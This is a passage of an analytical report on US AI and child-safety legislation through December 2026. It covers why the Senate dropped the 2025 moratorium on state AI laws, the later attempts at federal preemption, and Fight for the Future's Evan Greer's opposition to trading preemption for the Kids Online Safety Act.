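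### Why the moratorium lost

The Markup attributed the moratorium's defeat to the Republicans' slim majority. An amendment to remove the moratorium needed four Republican votes if all 47 Democrats supported it, because an amendment fails on a tie. Three other amendments failed 50–50 that night. Blackburn, Hawley, Moran, Johnson and Paul had all criticised the moratorium or looked likely to vote against it, and Collins and Murkowski cosponsored its removal. These seven were a small group of Republicans, but more than the four needed.

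The whole bill passed by only 51 votes to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie and Republicans Collins, Paul and Tillis voting against it. One more Republican defection, over AI or anything else, would have defeated it. Party leaders therefore had good reason to drop a provision that annoyed several of their own members and had little to do with taxes.

Blackburn's reversal decided the outcome that night. Before it, Cruz expected to win and reporters thought he might. But the moratorium might still have failed if she had kept to the deal. Six other possible rebels would have remained, two more than the Democrats needed, although some of them might have accepted the five-year version. Collins and Murkowski became sponsors only after the deal had collapsed, so their sponsorship does not show how they would have voted on the deal.

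The moratorium also put the bill at risk in the House. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, had voted for the bill in May but said in June that she had not known about the moratorium and would vote against the bill if it came back with the provision intact. The House had passed the first version by a single vote, so her opposition looked decisive, and Cantwell cited it at the 18 June briefing. The House approved the Senate's bill on 3 July by 218 votes to 214. Greene would have needed one other member to switch with her to defeat it, since her switch alone would have made the vote 217 to 215. But senators voting on 1 July could not know that margin, and the risk of losing the House was reason enough to be careful.

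The White House did not save the provision either. Cruz said that Trump supported the five-year version, but Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails* reported that the president's aides and advisers were split. It also cited a Wall Street Journal report that Bannon had helped stir up opposition. Many of Trump's supporters believed that large technology companies had stifled conservative voices, and they saw the moratorium as a favour to those companies. Blackburn similarly warned that companies could go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives".

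Each side could cite a poll. Common Sense Media announced on 29 May that its poll had found "strong bipartisan opposition" to the ban, according to a footnote in Law360. In June a poll by Morning Consult and TechNet, an industry lobby, found that most Americans supported a national AI standard and thought a patchwork of state laws would make it harder to compete with China. Both polls had sponsors with a stake in the results, but the findings are compatible, because a person can want a national standard and still object to losing state laws before one exists. This made the June poll weaker evidence for the moratorium, which contained no national standard.

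Campaigners credited public pressure. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America told The Markup that a wide range of advocacy groups had been key to the defeat. Demand Progress (2025) said its campaigns had led more than 100,000 people to contact Congress about "reckless AI policies", but this is the group's own figure and may include messages about other AI issues. The total also does not show which senators received the messages or whether any changed position.

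There is better evidence that the groups' arguments mattered. According to a press account reproduced by economicsecurity.us, groups' warnings about the full $42 billion in broadband money brought more scrutiny from the parliamentarian. The groups then attacked the loophole in the Blackburn–Cruz deal, and Blackburn backed out. The site belongs to an advocacy network whose political arm signed both Demand Progress letters, so it had an interest in sharing this account. Still, the order of events fits, and the account is more convincing about Blackburn than about the parliamentarian. Blackburn had justified the deal by its protections for children and artists, and that became difficult to do once child-safety groups publicly called the protections worthless. However, Cantwell's office was making both arguments at the same time, so the groups' influence cannot be separated from hers.

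The effect of Fight for the Future is even harder to isolate. Callers using the group's script asked for an amendment removing the moratorium, and the Senate adopted one. But other organisations were asking for the same thing that week, often by telephoning the same offices, and no count is known of the calls connected through the group's tool. In explaining their positions, the Republicans who decided the outcome spoke about children, artists, deepfakes, jobs, broadband and states' rights. They hardly mentioned facial recognition and biased software, the harms that Fight for the Future stressed most. The group probably added to the volume of complaints, and its signature made a broad coalition slightly broader. On the available evidence, the moratorium would very likely have failed without the group.

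## Greer's opposition to trading preemption for child-safety laws

The White House returned to preemption three weeks after the Senate vote, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules before giving the state discretionary AI money, though it said Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. Like the broadband version of the moratorium, the plan threatened states' funding, but it left their laws enforceable.

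House Republican leaders then planned to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) says that reports of the plan appeared on 17 November and Trump backed it the next day. Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025) added that they might combine preemption with rules on children's online safety, an early form of the trade Greer would attack in 2026. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, called the House's version of KOSA "toxic and toothless" and accused Republicans of using it to win a permanent ban on state AI laws. The attempt failed in December. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry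 is fighting a losing battle* concluded that the industry had used up political capital and gained very little.

Trump instead signed an executive order on 11 December. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" laws and withhold some of the remaining BEAD money from states that had them. He also asked officials to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

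An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law or stop a state from enforcing one, so the administration still needs a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it. Agencies can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but only with authority from Congress. The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills*, a post on an activist's blog, goes too far in saying that the order has no legal effect, because lawsuits and withheld grants can put pressure on a state. But that pressure had limited success, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway. By then the White House had published a roadmap in which it asked Congress for a law that would override state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan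 Action* (2026).

### The bargain with Blackburn

Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, became the White House's main negotiating partner in the Senate. Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026) reported on 8 June that she wanted the Senate version of KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification requirements in exchange for preemption of some state AI laws. The NO FAKES Act would create a property right in a person's voice and likeness, similar to the protection in Tennessee's ELVIS Act. Mitchell's *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (2026) reported that the package would also include the App Store Accountability Act, which would make app stores, chiefly Apple's and Google's, check their users' ages.

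This was less of a reversal for Blackburn than it looked, because the bargain met half of her 2025 condition for preemption. It included KOSA but not online privacy rules. She was also running for governor of Tennessee, and Zweifel-Keegan pointed out in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* that a legislative victory would help her there. The White House needed her because its earlier attempts had failed amid Republican infighting, and children's safety was the technology issue Republicans in both chambers most wanted to legislate on.

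Blackburn set two limits on the deal. Her spokesperson said it would not be "blanket" preemption of all laws on AI or child safety, and Blackburn insisted on KOSA's duty of care, which would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent listed harms to minors. The promise about preemption is weak. Blackburn could have kept it while blocking every state law on AI in hiring or on police use of facial recognition, since blocking those laws would not have harmed the children and artists she was bargaining for. Fight for the Future had most wanted to save these kinds of laws in 2025.

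The deal probably did not include a three-year block on state laws, although The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* reported that it did. Axios and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) both attributed the three years to a different proposal, a House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The Next Web probably mixed up the two proposals, because it also credited Blackburn's package with a federal AI standards centre and safety duties for developers, which Axios described as parts of the House draft. No reliable figure is known for how long Blackburn's version would have lasted.

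### Greer's statement on Meta

Greer was already fighting KOSA when the moratorium was before the Senate. In a letter campaign that Fight for the Future (2025) publicized on 24 June, Greer said that politicians who celebrated Pride while supporting such bills were helping Trump erase LGBTQ people from the internet. A year later, the White House bargain combined KOSA with preemption, which Fight for the Future also opposed.

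Meta dropped its opposition to KOSA on 16 June 2026, and Greer responded the next day in Fight for the Future's *Meta Latest Big Tech Company to Back KOSA*. Greer said Meta was working with Blackburn and Trump to "get what they really want: AI preemption". KOSA, Greer argued, would let companies keep harvesting data, leave their "predatory business model untouched" and help the largest companies against smaller competitors. Greer also said the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which would enforce KOSA's duty of care, would use it against LGBTQ speech, and that companies that removed such speech could say they were only obeying the law.

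Greer was right that Meta expected something in return but left out an important part of it, legal immunity. Two days after the statement, *Meta Lobbies Congress for Protection From Child-Harm Lawsuits* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal, reported that Meta had offered to drop its opposition in exchange for that immunity. The proposed clause would have protected online companies from all state-law claims over the safety or privacy of minors online. Meta and YouTube had recently lost the first such case to reach trial, with combined damages of $6 million, and Meta faced thousands more. A spokesperson denied that the clause amounted to blanket immunity, but its wording is hard to read any other way.

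Immunity was probably worth more to Meta in the short run than freedom from state AI laws. But Blackburn's office said it "would never consider" the clause, and Reuters found no sign that legislators would adopt it. Meta changed its position anyway, which makes Greer's explanation more plausible, since AI preemption and the app store bill were the benefits Meta could still reasonably expect. The app store bill would have moved much of the work of checking ages to Apple and Google.

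The charge about Meta's business model is partly right. KOSA would require platforms to take care with features such as infinite scrolling, notifications and photo filters that change a person's appearance. Scrolling and notifications keep young people looking at advertisements, so restricting these features would affect how Meta makes money. But the duty of care doesn't ban the collection of personal data, and age checks could increase it.

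Axios' *Meta settlement highlights Congress deadlock on kids' online safety* (2026) quotes a Meta official who told reporters in August that legislation would be better than a court settlement because it could "immediately bind all of our competitors to the same rules". The remark fits Greer's suspicion about smaller competitors, though a company that has to change its products has an obvious, less sinister reason to want its rivals to change theirs too.

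### What the duty of care would do to speech

Blackburn and her Democratic co-author, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, spent June defending the duty of care mainly against the House, which had left it out of its own bill. Blackburn argued that without it companies would keep "putting profit before the safety of our children". After the House vote, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026) called the result a "pale imitation" of accountability.

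State attorneys general supported the senators. In a letter published by the National Association of Attorneys General (2026), they wrote that social media companies knew their products harmed young people's mental health and carried on anyway. Many of the signers' offices had investigated or sued Meta and TikTok, so they knew the evidence better than most politicians. The letter is a good argument against relying on voluntary measures, but Greer's objection was about who would enforce the duty and against what.

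The Senate bill, as Blackburn and Blumenthal introduced it in May 2025, contains several protections for speech that Greer's statement does not mention. The duty it places on platforms applies to their design features, not directly to posts, and does not require them to stop minors from searching for anything. The bill also bars the government from enforcing the duty based on the viewpoints users express. The FTC would have to bring a case and persuade a court, and it would get no power to approve or delete posts. Greer's claim that the commission "will be able to control what you see online" is therefore too strong.

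The weak point is the list of harms, which includes eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). A recommendation system is a design feature, but its effect on a teenager's anxiety depends largely on what it recommends. A company worried about being sued could redesign its feed, or it could stop recommending posts on subjects that officials dislike, such as gender transition. The second option is cheaper and much harder for outsiders to detect. The FTC might not need to sue, and the ban on viewpoint-based enforcement would not apply to a company that removed posts on its own initiative.

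Platforms' responses to earlier federal laws against sex trafficking show that companies facing legal risk may delete far more than the law requires. Brookings' *Children's online safety laws are failing LGBTQ youth* describes how Craigslist closed its personal ads, Reddit shut forums where sex workers discussed safety, and Tumblr banned adult content with a filter that also caught LGBTQ educational material and pictures of socks. The comparison with KOSA is imperfect because those laws exposed platforms to liability for what their users posted, while KOSA deals with design. Tumblr was also under pressure from Apple, which had removed its app from the App Store.

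Greer's fear of this particular FTC has some basis too. In July 2025 the commission held a workshop on the "dangers" of gender-affirming care for minors. Blackburn listed protecting children from "the transgender" among conservative priorities in a 2023 video that also promoted KOSA, though her office denied that the bill targeted any group. The objection also comes from outside the left. According to The Next Web, the free-speech group FIRE warned that KOSA would let the FTC hold platforms responsible for lawful speech.

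The House bill would reduce the problem. It would require "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against a shorter list of harms: threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and financial deception. Most of these are already crimes or close to it, so officials would have less room to treat an unpopular opinion as a harm. Jenna Leventoff of the ACLU thought the House wording could still lead to takedowns, but of "a lot less information", according to The Nexus of Privacy. Blackburn and Blumenthal's complaint that the bill is weaker does not address this advantage.

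### The 2025 opponents divide

The groups that opposed the moratorium had never agreed about KOSA, and their disagreement began to matter when the White House offered child-safety legislation in exchange for preemption. ParentsSOS, a group of parents who have lost children to online harms, campaigns for KOSA and celebrated the 99–1 vote against the moratorium. The White House was offering such parents legislation they had wanted for years, but only if they accepted the preemption they had just helped to stop. Fight for the Future did not face this dilemma because it opposed both KOSA and preemption.

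Most child-safety campaigners rejected the trade, or at least distrusted it. Tech Oversight Project's *Meta Wants to Co-Opt KOSA to Get Out of Court* reported that advocates wanted a "clean" Senate KOSA and that the negotiators appeared to be shutting bereaved parents out of the talks. Josh Golin of the child-safety group Fairplay said that companies like Meta accept a duty of care "if they get their pound of flesh in return". Greer made much the same appeal in the June statement, arguing that the companies' willingness to support KOSA in return for so little should make "good faith supporters" of the bill reconsider.

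The attorneys general share Fight for the Future's opposition to preemption but reject its view of the duty of care. In May, 44 of them opposed the House package, the KIDS Act, because it would override state laws on children's safety, including some on AI, according to *Attorney General Ellison and bipartisan coalition oppose KIDS Act* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). House negotiators narrowed the preemption in June so that states could pass stricter laws. Demand Progress, which had organized the main 2025 letters, criticized the KIDS Act for gutting state laws on chatbots and leaving major online harms uncovered. It objected that the bill did too little to regulate companies, whereas Greer feared that the Senate's version would give the government too much influence over speech.

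The senators behind the moratorium's removal also split over KOSA. Cantwell joined Blackburn in defending the Senate's version against the House's. Markey criticized KOSA when the Senate Commerce Committee voted on it in August, though he missed the vote. In a Fight for the Future (2026) statement the next day, Greer praised Markey for "real leadership" and urged Senate Democrats to follow him rather than side with Blackburn.

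### State power over AI and federal power over speech

Greer's position can look inconsistent because Fight for the Future wants governments to be able to restrict AI, while Greer opposes giving them similar power over social media. Colorado's AI Act, which the group held up as a model in 2025, adds to that impression because it is also based on a duty of reasonable care.

The main difference is the kind of harm each law's duty covers. Colorado's act covers discriminatory decisions, such as a rejected job application, which an investigator can look for by comparing how the software treats different groups. Some of the harms KOSA covers reach teenagers through what they read and watch, so preventing those harms easily turns into deciding what teenagers should see. A ban on police facial recognition is even easier to reconcile with Greer's view, because it limits the government's own power.

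Matt Lane, senior policy counsel at Fight for the Future, explained the group's view on preemption most fully in a statement published on 4 December 2025 (Fight for the Future, 2025). He opposed preemption in KOSA, in a children's privacy bill called COPPA 2.0 and in AI law because it "lowers the ceiling" for protection when Congress should be raising the floor. A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed, while a ceiling stops them from going further. Lane said that some changes to the House's KOSA had improved it and that his remaining concern was preemption. So the group does not oppose every federal rule for platforms, and it defends state laws because of what they do for people's rights.

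That principle is coherent but leaves hard cases, because states also pass laws that the group dislikes. Texas, for instance, has an age verification law for app stores, which a federal judge found likely to violate the First Amendment. Refusing all preemption means relying on courts to deal with such laws. Some state AI laws also regulate speech directly, including rules on political deepfakes and on what chatbots may tell children. In the June statement, Greer gives no test for which of these a free-speech campaigner should defend, and the claim that state laws protect rights is not a sufficient test.

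### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The House passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June (Representative Lieu's office, *Kids’ safety package wins House approval*, 2026). Three days earlier, Greer had predicted on Bluesky that the House might well pass its "bad version" of KOSA but would probably fail to agree with the Senate. That prediction has held up so far. The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own version on 5 August and sent it to the full Senate (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). Sarah Philips, Fight for the Future's campaign director, called the exercise "political theater" in the group's release that day (Fight for the Future, 2026). The release attacks KOSA at length but doesn't mention AI preemption, which suggests that the committee had not attached preemption to the bill.

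By late June, child-safety groups were uncomfortable with Blackburn's bargain and White House factions disagreed about how many state laws to block, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated*. In August, Axios referred to a deal that "would have" preempted state AI regulation, suggesting that the deal was no longer expected to happen.

Preemption then became part of a different negotiation, over a bill about catastrophic AI risks. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on the bill in September with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes, let the government block the release of unsafe ones, and override state AI laws. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it would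 replace at least some state rules with federal ones. But rules about catastrophes would not help a tenant rejected by biased software, so the bill could still leave the gap that Fight for the Future complained about. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

| Proposal | Effect on state law | Position in early December 2026 |
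|---|---|---|
| Senate KOSA | States may protect minors more strictly | Approved in committee; no known floor vote |
| House KIDS Act | Sets a minimum that states may exceed | Passed the House only |
| Blackburn–White House package | Would block AI laws on some subjects | No known vote |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Would block some AI laws for three years | No known vote |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Would override state AI laws | Talks stalled in September |

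Congress had still not blocked the states' AI laws, and the December 2025 order remained a means of pressure rather than a substitute for a statute. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) writes that Democrats will then control both chambers. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is possible. A Democratic majority might not suit Greer, since many Democrats support KOSA and Klobuchar was negotiating over a bill that would override state AI laws.
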